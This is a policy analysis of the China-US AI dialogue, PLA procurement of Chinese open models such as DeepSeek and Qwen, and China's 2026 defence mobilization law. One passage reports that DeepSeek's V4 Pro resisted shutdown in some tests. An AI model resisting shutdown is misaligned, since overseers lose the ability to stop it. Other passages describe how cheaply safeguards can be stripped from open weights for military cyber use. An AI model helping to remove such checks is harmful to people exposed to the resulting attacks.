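Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Their previous talks on AI, in May 2024, led later that year to an agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

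The United States and China described their new AI talks differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, but China's ambassador in Washington had earlier spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Bessent expected a first meeting within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

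Chinese experts mostly wanted modest cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested joint exercises, a way to report incidents and exchanges on safety evaluation. Xiao also worried that one government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured sharing methods for red-teaming and evaluation, but wrote that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US".

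In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the idea a Cold War tactic. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry was more polite, saying that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

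Asia Society expected Trump and Xi to meet on 24 September and thought AI governance might come up. On 15 October, Concordia AI published a brief on what was next for the AI talks after the summit. The talks therefore seem to have continued after the meeting, though this does not amount to an agreement on testing or limits.

### Real concern, diplomacy and state control

There is good evidence that Chinese concern about catastrophic risk is real. It appears in three successive frameworks, each more concrete about loss of control than the last, and Xi has raised it in speeches. Chinese scientists have given much stronger warnings for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk, quotes Yi Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term.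 MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its selection makes them seem more common than they are.

The framework's treatment of open models is more persuasive than any of these quotations. TC260 writes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. A document written purely to help China abroad would probably have left this out, because it is awkward for the Chinese developers whose business depends on open weights.

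Other passages are easier to explain as diplomacy. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit them and users cannot adjust their rules, a complaint that applies mainly to American companies. It counts foreign export controls as a safety risk and recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for international rules. The foreign ministry cited the framework within a day, when asked about American calls for a slowdown. Such calls would also be inconvenient for China, which is trying to catch up.

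This framework is voluntary, and it is weaker evidence of state control than the rules officials enforce, which are mainly content rules for public chatbots. CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones tend to emphasise compliance with domestic law, policy and values. Regulators can also cite a broad idea of *anquan* (safety or security) to demand access to a company's models and data, whatever danger they have in mind.

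These motives can coexist, since a government may fear losing control of AI and still use that fear to strengthen its position. The clearest sign that catastrophic risk had become a priority would be an official decision that disadvantaged a Chinese developer, such as an order to hold back a capable model. Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights is weaker evidence, because the company presented it as its own decision.

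## How the Chinese military obtains civilian AI models

The PLA has asked suppliers for systems built on models from at least five of the eight leading developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). Most of the public evidence concerns published weights, which a contractor or military unit can install without the developer's help. TC260 warns in its framework that users can weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. The developer's tests cover only the original model, and any testing of an altered version is up to the contractor or the PLA. The PLA does not have to file these systems with the CAC because it does not offer them to the public.

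### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the notices cover drones, virtual reality and data processing as well as language models. 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent where they named one.

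| Type of supplier | How CSET classed it | Repeat winners | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprise | Reports that the state owns it | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institution | University or research institute | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendor | Company that reports no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

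Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners but earned about 26% of the money. Not all of them can be called private, because CSET relied on what companies reported about themselves and thinks many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state.

Most of them are also very different from frontier developers. At least 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum that shareholders have committed to invest). The ones that CSET profiles mainly sell drones, satellite software and combat simulators.

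iFlytek Digital, the most successful vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system and another for speech processing and translation. Until 2021, it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. A company that signed the commitments can evidently have close relations with a military supplier that did not.

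The notices exclude classified purchases, some from the first four months of 2023 are missing, and just over a quarter give no price. CSET points out that a company that does well in a public tender may later get contracts by private invitation. A frontier developer could therefore be working for the PLA without appearing in the data. The data also end in December 2024, before most of the known requests for DeepSeek.

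### What the PLA asks suppliers to deliver

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Many gave the winner only three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work. Budgets were mostly small, and the researchers think that many of the projects were prototypes and that the PLA did not expect much from any single one.

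Three months may be enough to build an existing model into a new system but is hardly enough to train a frontier model, so these deadlines favour models with published weights. They also leave little time for safety testing. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro fifteen weeks after the model's release, which is longer than the shortest of these projects was supposed to take.

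Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met that condition in either year, yet PLA units asked for its models. An older contractor could bid and build DeepSeek's weights into its own product.

Some requests set numerical standards. One PLA buyer wanted cameras that could identify a person from a 60-degree side view of the face with up to 97% accuracy. Another wanted a deepfake detector delivered with three benchmark datasets. These standards measure whether a product does its job, and a cyber weapon could meet them while being very dangerous to everyone except its user.

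The PLA pays for some work on reliability. McFaul and colleagues list a contract for Beijing Jiaotong University to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying it. They also list one for Tsinghua University to produce software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones, which may help to stress-test their targeting. But Probasco and colleagues had no information on how any of the requested systems performed in tests or in use, or whether the PLA adopted them. The requests cannot show how strict the PLA is when it accepts a finished product.

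### DeepSeek, Qwen and their rivals

DeepSeek is the best-documented case. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computing systems on Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work.

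That year, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. It saw a dozen PLA tenders indicating use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

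Reuters could not verify the Xi'an figures or determine whether all the products existed. A patent is weak evidence of a working weapon, and a tender is evidence only of what a buyer wanted. The Xi'an system's speed is also not evidence that its assessments were good.

PLA buyers have also asked for AI to help with offensive work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attack and defence. The unit wanted the range to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other units asked for DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack".

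By 2026 the PLA was naming more developers. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on its purchases in November, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the records they found:

- In October 2024, a buyer wanted Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
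- In May 2026, a project called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run on an internal network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents.
- In July 2026, a buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

As the medical example illustrates, much of what an army does with a language model is office work. The May project suggests that military buyers treat Chinese open models as largely interchangeable. If so, one developer's refusal to cooperate would make little difference to the PLA, which could use a competitor's open weights or those of the developer that refused.

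It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek or Alibaba took part in these projects. Neither company answered Reuters' questions about military use. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The claim may rest on classified intelligence, but the tenders do not establish it, because a PLA contractor can use DeepSeek's weights without the company's cooperation.

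### Four routes into the armed forces

#### Downloading the weights

A PLA laboratory can download a model and run it on its own machines. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, according to McFaul and Bresnick.

A downloaded model retains the refusals its developer trained into it, but not the guardrails the developer runs around its own service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The PLA would want to remove refusals to write attack code from a model used in a cyber range, because they would hinder practice attacks.

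Published test results describe the model before anyone altered it, and further training can add dangerous abilities, as it did with GLM-5.3. The December 2024 commitments bind only the companies that signed them. A laboratory that retrains a signatory's model has not promised to red-team the result, and nobody outside the PLA can test that version.

Copying the model's weights also copies its faults. A military copy of V4 Pro might resist shutdown, as the original did in some tests, unless someone found the problem and trained it out. An isolated network would make it harder for an agent to reach outside systems, but would not protect the military systems on that network.

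Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that some Chinese military researchers were training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The American companies' safety tests would not cover the resulting systems.

#### Buying from an integrator

An integrator is a contractor that combines a model with chips, software and sometimes a vehicle. Most of the DeepSeek contracts in Jamestown's study involve integrators. The P60 probably does too, because Landship Information Technology installs AI systems in Norinco's vehicles, so Norinco may never have needed to deal with DeepSeek.

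The integrator is best placed to test the altered model because it knows what it changed. It will presumably test whatever the contract specifies, and with three to six months to deliver, it has little reason to test more. 100 Trust is not listed among the signatories of the December 2024 commitments. DeepSeek signed them, but its signature does not bind its customers or the users of its weights.

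The PLA disciplines its suppliers, and SecurityWeek reports that enforcement has increased. The research group Natto connects the increase with 2024 rules on competitive bidding for military equipment and with the growing role of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. These rules concern honest bidding, so they may keep out some dishonest contractors, but they are not evidence that anyone checks a model for dangerous behaviour.

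#### Contracting with the developer

A direct contract would probably be the safest of the four routes, because the developer's own engineers could adapt the model, repeat their earlier tests and fix any problems they found. The December 2024 commitments would arguably also apply if the developer had signed them.

There is little public evidence of such contracts. The strongest hint concerns Z.ai. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been buying a model, asking for technical advice or warning the company about its security. The two Republican chairmen who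 led the inquiry want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, which is a reason to treat the committees' interpretation with caution, though not to dismiss the visits.

Outsiders would find it hard to check how a developer tested a private military version of its model. Concordia AI and the British and American institutes test models that they can access through a public service or download. They can't access a custom model on a PLA network, and the contract for it might be classified.

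#### State direction

Officials could also order a developer to supply or modify a model. CNAS found no statute requiring companies to take part in military-civil fusion in peacetime, and the next section covers compulsory powers for emergencies. None of the procurement records described here shows an order to a frontier developer. The PLA may not need such an order while the weights are free to download.

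Under state direction, the developer's engineers might run the same tests as under a contract, but officials would set the deadline and decide which results were acceptable. The Chinese safety commitments would give the developer no grounds to refuse.

If open weights became scarce and the PLA could no longer download the best Chinese model, it would have to buy the model or demand it from the developer. The developer would then be more closely involved in testing the military version and in any harm it did.

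### What PLA writers say about unreliable AI

Chinese military writers worry about unreliable models, and some want more testing. Cheung and Lau cite a comparison of two DeepSeek models by writers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy. It found that R1 was too large for small unmanned platforms. V3 suited them better but reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In their evaluations, defence research institutes complained about fluctuating delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

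A civilian safety researcher might make that last complaint. Other military analysts feared that attackers could manipulate open-source systems, that data could leak, or that opaque decisions would weaken human oversight of lethal operations. Supporters of wider deployment responded with a three-layer security scheme of federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. These measures would help establish who had used or tampered with a model, but they would help less when a model selected the wrong target without any tampering.

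Institutions that favour DeepSeek also say that its claimed advantages must be verified to PLA standards, so the model's critics and supporters within the PLA agree on the need for testing, at least in print. But many of these writers are academics, and the buyers who set three-month deadlines may have other priorities.

The official position on human control is even firmer. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper. The number that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the newspaper's overall coverage of AI grew about 2.6-fold. The usual argument is that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

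Lim counted phrases by keyword and warns that nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation, so the figures reflect what the institution has committed itself to, not what officers privately believe. However, Lim also sees strong pressure toward relying on AI, arguing that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Probasco and colleagues likewise think a lack of trust in officers' decisions may be one reason the PLA wants AI decision support.

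If Lim is right, the PLA has a motive to rely on AI more heavily than its own writers recommend. It could still want just as much testing, because a leader who distrusts his officers has good reason to want reliable machines. An army is also directly harmed when its own system ignores a shutdown command or exceeds its permissions, so commanders want much the same tests for these failures as researchers who worry about loss of control.

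Civilian testers and the PLA have different interests when it comes to misuse. A civilian tester measures how well a model can break into networks to decide whether it is safe to release, while a PLA cyber unit might run the same test and prefer the model with the higher score. The military's concern about reliability is therefore some reason to expect it to keep testing whether its systems obey orders, but little reason to expect it to limit the harm they can do to an enemy, or to civilians if the systems spread.

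### The US list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies every year. Fortune reported that an earlier version of the June 2026 list appeared in February and that the Pentagon withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* explains, usually in a sentence or two, why each company was listed. Several of the listed companies signed the December 2024 commitments. In the table, SASAC is the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies.

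| Company | Ground stated by the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; contributes to military-civil fusion because of affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | Same as Alibaba |
| SenseTime | Same as Alibaba |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| 360 | Affiliation with the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security |

The notice does not explain what the affiliations consist of. It mentions no contract, product or model for any of these companies, and the entry for Alibaba does not refer to the PLA. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it has not published, but the grounds it has made public are weak.

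The list also omits DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, although PLA procurement records include requests for models from all four. This may be because the law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Z.ai is instead on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

Some members of Congress wanted DeepSeek on the Pentagon's list as well. Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025) were among nine lawmakers who asked the defence secretary in a December 2025 letter to add more companies. Lokmat Times' *Nine US lawmakers urge War Department to list Chinese tech firms* reported that DeepSeek was one of the companies they proposed, and cited Jamestown as saying that it had defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. In Cheung and Lau's study for Jamestown, however, contracts of that size belong to 100 Trust and are for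 hardware. It is easy to confuse a PLA supplier with the developer of the free model it uses, but doing so makes the developer look much more deeply involved than the evidence shows.

Placement on the 1260H list limits Pentagon purchases from a company and bars Pentagon contracts with firms that use the same lobbyists, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that lobbyists who also worked for American defence contractors dropped their Chinese clients.

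The companies reject the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" designation. OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026) quotes Alibaba as saying that it is neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". In its lawsuit, Alibaba also said that no board member had any military affiliation and that it built its products for retail, logistics and business computing, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless", according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba, Baidu, and BYD Flagged as 'Chinese Military Company' by Pentagon*. Tencent has been trying to get its designation removed since 2025.

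Alibaba's statement about its products could be accurate even though the PLA wants Qwen for a command system. A company can design a model for shops and offices, publish the weights and have no dealings with the soldiers who later use them. Removing Alibaba from the list therefore would not show that the PLA had stopped using Qwen, and keeping it there does not prevent a military laboratory from downloading the next version.

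## The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2026

In a crisis, the Chinese state would give orders to AI developers mainly through the National Defense Mobilization Law, which lets it direct civilians and civilian property to defence. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. The law applies to AI developers on the same terms as other organisations. The state fairly clearly has the power to call up a developer's engineers and take its servers, but its legal basis for taking unpublished model weights is less certain.

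### From the 2010 law to the 2026 revision

China's original National Defense Mobilization Law took effect in July 2010. It has 72 articles, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2010). Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) reports that legislators gave a draft revision its first reading on 27 April 2026.

Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, explained the reasons for the revision in an October interview with a military newspaper. The Communist Party decided in 2019 to reform the mobilization system, and in October 2021 the Standing Committee temporarily changed how parts of the old law applied during the reform. The revision makes the results permanent. Xu also said that the old law no longer suited modern war, which depends more on information technology and AI. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy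 o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis by a Polish research institute, concludes that the new law is not revolutionary but significantly expands the state's ability to mobilize resources quickly, including technological and digital ones.

人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published the official text in a notice, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The text differs from the April draft on several points that matter to developers.

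| | 2010 law | April 2026 draft | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 72 | 80 | 82 |
| "Development interests" as a ground for mobilization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data | No rule | A data service system | Adds the lawful collection and use of data |
| Emerging fields | No rule | No rule | The state develops mobilization forces in them |
| Supply-chain assessments | No | Yes | Yes |
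| Duty to answer mobilization surveys | Not explicit | Only a penalty for refusing | Explicit |
| Title of the chapter on civilian property | Requisition | Requisition | Expropriation and requisition |

The article numbers also changed between the draft and the law. Supply-chain assessments, for example, moved from Article 44 to Article 46. Hoffman's analysis of the draft therefore uses the old numbers and could not cover the rules on emerging fields or expropriation, which legislators added later.

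### Who can declare mobilization, and when

Under Article 13, the Standing Committee decides on nationwide general mobilization or partial mobilization. The State Council and the Central Military Commission propose the mobilization, and the president issues the order after the Standing Committee decides. Xi Jinping is both president and chairman of the military commission, so he takes part in the proposal and the order.

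A National Defense Mobilization Commission coordinates mobilization under the party leadership. OSW argues that the revision strengthens the role of the party and of Xi personally, and in practice removes state bodies from the decision to mobilize. Those bodies formally keep their roles. OSW is probably right about who would really decide, but the formal procedure still matters to outsiders because a mobilization order would show them that the state's powers over companies had changed.

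There may be no such sign at first. Article 14 lets the State Council and the military commission act before the Standing Committee has decided, if a direct threat requires an immediate response. They can take any necessary mobilization measures that the law provides for, but must report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The scope of this power is slightly unclear, because many of the law's duties begin only once "the state" has decided to mobilize. The natural reading is that an emergency decision by the two bodies is enough to trigger those duties, since the power would otherwise achieve very little.

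The law allows mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are threatened, and does not require war. *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, concludes that the revision probably broadens the cases in which China can use the law, potentially to situations short of war.

The conclusion about situations short of war is sound, but the change is smaller than it looks. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in China Daily's translation, already made "development interests" a ground for mobilization. *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne's 2024 testimony to a US congressional commission, already described a system for both war and other emergencies. Under the 2026 law, only the emergency shortcut requires a "direct threat",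 though the Institute for the Study of War presents this as the general condition for using the law. An ordinary declaration requires only a threat.

The 2010 law already covered threats to national unity, so mobilization in a crisis over Taiwan would not depend on the new wording. "Development interests", which the law does not define, would matter more in an economic conflict. Zhang Cong, who teaches at the National Defence University, wrote in the PLA's official newspaper in November that these interests now extend to supply chains, energy routes and communications networks far beyond China's borders, and that fields such as AI have become important to them. On that view, a foreign embargo that crippled Chinese AI companies might justify partial mobilization. This is an inference from a scholar's explanation, and no official body has interpreted the law this way.

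### Are AI developers directly bound?

Hoffman's claim that AI developers answer directly to wartime planning is correct in one sense. Article 10 of the adopted law requires all organisations and citizens, and therefore AI developers, to carry out lawful preparations in peacetime and to complete their assigned tasks after the state decides to mobilise.

The law does not give AI developers duties of their own. Its provisions on technology are mostly instructions to the state. Under Article 8, the state promotes advanced technology in mobilization and develops mobilization forces in emerging fields. The article does not name AI or require companies to do anything. Chinese planners do have AI in mind, though, since Zhang lists data, computing power and unmanned systems as new resources for mobilization.

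Article 7 directs the state to set up a data service system, to collect and use data closely related to mobilization "according to law", and to keep the data secure. It creates no separate duty to hand data over, so officials would need another provision or a later regulation to require that. Such a regulation could reach very far, since nobody has defined "closely related". Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells intelligence on Chinese businesses, also overstates the law. The brief reads Article 7 as authority to collect any closely related data from any Chinese entity, and concludes that no meaningful legal barrier remains between companies' data and the military.

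Whether a developer has more specific duties depends mainly on its business. Four sets of provisions could matter:

- **Military research and production.** Under Articles 45 to 47, the state keeps a reserve of capacity for military research, production and repair. An organisation that takes on such a task must stock the technology, data and software it needs, maintain a technical team and hold regular drills. Article 48 relies on encouragement and the market to attract participants.
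- **Supply to military contractors.** After a decision to mobilise, Article 49 requires anyone who provides technology, data or software for these military tasks to serve them first.
- **Assessments and design requirements.** Government and military departments assess the security of military supply chains under Article 46 and take measures on the results. They also keep a catalogue of construction projects and products that must meet defence requirements. The catalogue could include a large data centre, though the law does not mention one.
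- **Defence service.** According to Datenna, Article 60 assigns support duties, with training in peacetime, to organisations in sectors such as telecommunications, cybersecurity, energy, medicine and the news media.

The second of these is the easiest for a developer to overlook. A developer that has never dealt with the PLA but supplies software to a military contractor could still have to put that contractor ahead of its commercial customers. If the contractor only downloaded the model's weights, the developer may have no continuing supply to prioritise.

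Datenna does not list AI development among the sectors for defence service. Some signatories of the 2024 safety commitments, such as China Mobile in telecommunications and 360 in cybersecurity, clearly belong to the listed sectors. Alibaba and Tencent might be covered through their cloud and security businesses. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would be harder to fit into the list.

### Requisition and expropriation

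The Institute for the Study of War writes that the revised law lets the government expropriate private property (take permanent ownership of it) "instead of" requisitioning it (taking it for temporary use). Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* repeats the point, citing the institute.

The 2026 revision keeps requisition and adds expropriation. The title of chapter 10 names both, followed by compensation. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), published on the legislature's English site, also lists both. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, likewise describes the change as an expansion from requisition to expropriation and requisition.

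Legislators did add expropriation in the last four months, since it was absent from the chapter's title in both the 2010 law and the April draft. They seem to have added little text with it, because the last six chapters have 26 articles in both the draft and the law. Yang Tai-yuan, who heads a Taiwanese security company, told Radio Taiwan International that the law was essentially "a blank check", because the state could expropriate or requisition the property of any company operating in China, whoever owned it. He is right that private ownership is no defence, but the draft also sets several conditions for requisition.

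Under the April draft, requisition can begin only after the state has decided to mobilise and only if its own reserves cannot meet the need in time. A military unit must submit a request, and a government at county level or above then organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a certificate. The draft exempts homes, household necessities and the essential property of institutions such as nurseries and care homes. Datenna describes similar exemptions in the adopted law, but none of these would protect an AI company.

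The draft makes an exception for military exercises and training, which can involve requisitions without any mobilization. Separate rules made by the State Council and the military commission would govern these requisitions, so the state could borrow a company's equipment for an exercise in peacetime.

### An imaginary developer

Suppose a private developer in Chengdu has 800 employees, a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and a public chatbot on file with the CAC. It has published the weights of an older model and is still testing a stronger one. It has no contract with the PLA, but it provides software support to a company that builds military command systems. A crisis over Taiwan then leads to partial mobilization in several provinces, including Sichuan, where Chengdu is.

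| Stage | What the developer faces | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | A survey of its resources | Stated in Article 26 |
| Peacetime | Questions about its chips, engineers and models | Inferred |
| Declaration | A duty to complete assigned tasks | Stated in Article 10 |
| Mobilization | Priority for its military customer | Stated in Article 49 |
| Mobilization | A call-up of engineers | Stated in the draft |
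| Mobilization | An order for those engineers to adapt a model | Inferred |
| Mobilization | Requisition of its servers | Stated in the draft, reported of the law |
| Mobilization | An order to hand over the unreleased weights | Inferred |
| Afterwards | Return of property, or compensation | Stated in the draft |
| After a refusal | Compulsion and a fine | Stated in the draft, reported of the law |

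#### Surveys and preparation

The survey comes first because officials need to know what resources exist before they can mobilise them. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law, interviewed alongside Xu, described the surveys as the way to find this out. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry, by far the world's largest, could meet only 60% of wartime needs. They mostly blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms, Domino Theory reports.

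The developer must answer the survey truthfully, completely and on time. Article 26 does not list the questions, but an official who regards computing power as a mobilization resource would presumably ask how many chips the company has. From the answers, the state would learn where a capable model is, but the survey transfers nothing to the state. Local officials have a reason to take the survey seriously, because Articles 5 and 6 introduce performance targets for mobilization work and assessments of each area's capabilities.

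The mobilization law does not let officials demand the model itself in peacetime. To get access before a declaration, they would have to rely on provisions of other laws, such as the CAC's inspection powers over public chatbots or the vague duties in the National Security Law.

#### Staff

After the declaration, the Chengdu government can call on the company's employees for defence service, which the draft defines as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep public order. Men are liable from 18 to 60 and women from 18 to 55, but the age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills. Adapting a model for the army would probably count as supporting military operations. Engineers called up to do this would work under military command, and the company would have to keep paying them.

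The exemptions cover people such as schoolteachers, carers and pregnant women. They do not cover staff who test AI models, although a local government may exempt other people. Some engineers might also belong to the militia or the reserves, and the army could then call them up as soldiers.

#### Computing power

Servers are the simplest case. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that people use for production, services or daily life, which plainly includes a rack of AI chips. The government could take 2,000 of the company's 10,000 chips, or perhaps leave them in place and reserve them for military work. The military customer could get some of the same benefit without a requisition through its right to priority under Article 49. That article lists software but not computing time, so it is unclear whether it covers access to a model over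 the internet.

#### Model weights

The army needs no order to get the older model, because it can download the weights. An order for the unreleased model would be harder to justify. Its weights are neither a facility nor a building, so officials would have to count them as "other materials", and the Chinese word (*wuzi*) normally means physical goods. Articles 47 and 49 also list technology, data and software separately from equipment and materials, which suggests that legislators did not think of software as a kind of material.

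Even if *wuzi* does not cover model weights, officials could requisition the servers that hold them, or rely on the draft's catch-all for "other special measures". They could also invoke Article 49, but it governs whom a supplier serves first and probably does not oblige a company to hand over something it has never sold. In wartime, a company would be unlikely to risk its future by disputing the meaning of *wuzi*. Still, the law does not explicitly provide for seizing the weights. That officials would use it this way is an inference.

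Expropriation matters less for model weights than for a ship or a factory, because the army can keep a copy and go on using the model after returning the original. The practical difference is for the company, which could continue developing and selling the model after a requisition but might have no right to after an expropriation.

#### Compensation

The government must return requisitioned property promptly after use. Under the draft, it must first restore anything it has modified, and must pay fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses and for property that is lost or beyond repair. If the army kept the 2,000 chips for 90 days and ruined 40, the company would have a strong claim for the 40. It would have a weaker claim for customers who left because the service slowed, since officials could call that loss indirect.

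Under a separate rule for military research and production in Article 49 of the adopted law, the state compensates organisations for direct economic losses from taking on such tasks. The article does not mention companies that only supply those organisations, so the developer might get nothing for putting its military customer first. Losses from a copied model would be even harder to value, because the company would still have its weights but would no longer control who else had a copy.

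#### Refusal

If the company refuses to hand over its servers, the government orders it to comply by a deadline under the draft. If it still refuses, officials can force it to comply and may also fine it, though the draft gives no amount. The same penalties apply to a company that withholds survey data, supplies substandard military goods or stops its employees from reporting for service. Serious cases can lead to prosecution under other laws. Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*, a Nepalese news report, indicates that the adopted law keeps penalties and fines for refusal and deliberate delay. Stalling as Didi did would be riskier under these rules than it was in peacetime.

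Officials also face discipline if they fail to register requisitioned property, return it or pay compensation. But a company might wait a long time for a remedy. If a mobilization order prevents lawsuits, arbitration, administrative appeals or state compensation claims from proceeding normally, the draft pauses them and their time limits.

### Special measures and wartime information control

The April draft also lets officials control finance, transport, telecommunications, the press, information networks, energy, trade and several other sectors in the areas under mobilization. It allows special working arrangements inside companies, which could presumably mean longer shifts, and restrictions on movement. The State Council and the military commission decide on these measures. The agencies carrying them out must stay within their authority and the set area and period, and must stop when the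 measures are no longer necessary.

AI is not on the draft's list of sectors, but a public chatbot depends on telecommunications and information networks. Officials could use controls on those networks to limit the chatbot's service, shut it down in certain provinces or give some users priority. None of these steps appears in the draft.

Datenna reports that legislators added a requirement that special measures be necessary, reasonable and timely. In principle, an official who shut down every chatbot in China because of a local emergency would violate the first two conditions. It is not clear that the conditions also limit orders for staff or property. Their strength also depends on who enforces them. Domino Theory points out that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, so the practical check would probably come from higher officials.

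The draft's rules on information go further than the ordinary content rules for chatbots. After a decision to mobilise, government and military bodies are to publish and explain authoritative information, manage communications platforms more strictly and act against violations. News and online media must help with publicity. A chatbot that answers questions about the war would probably count as a platform, so its developer would have to keep its answers consistent with official accounts as they changed.

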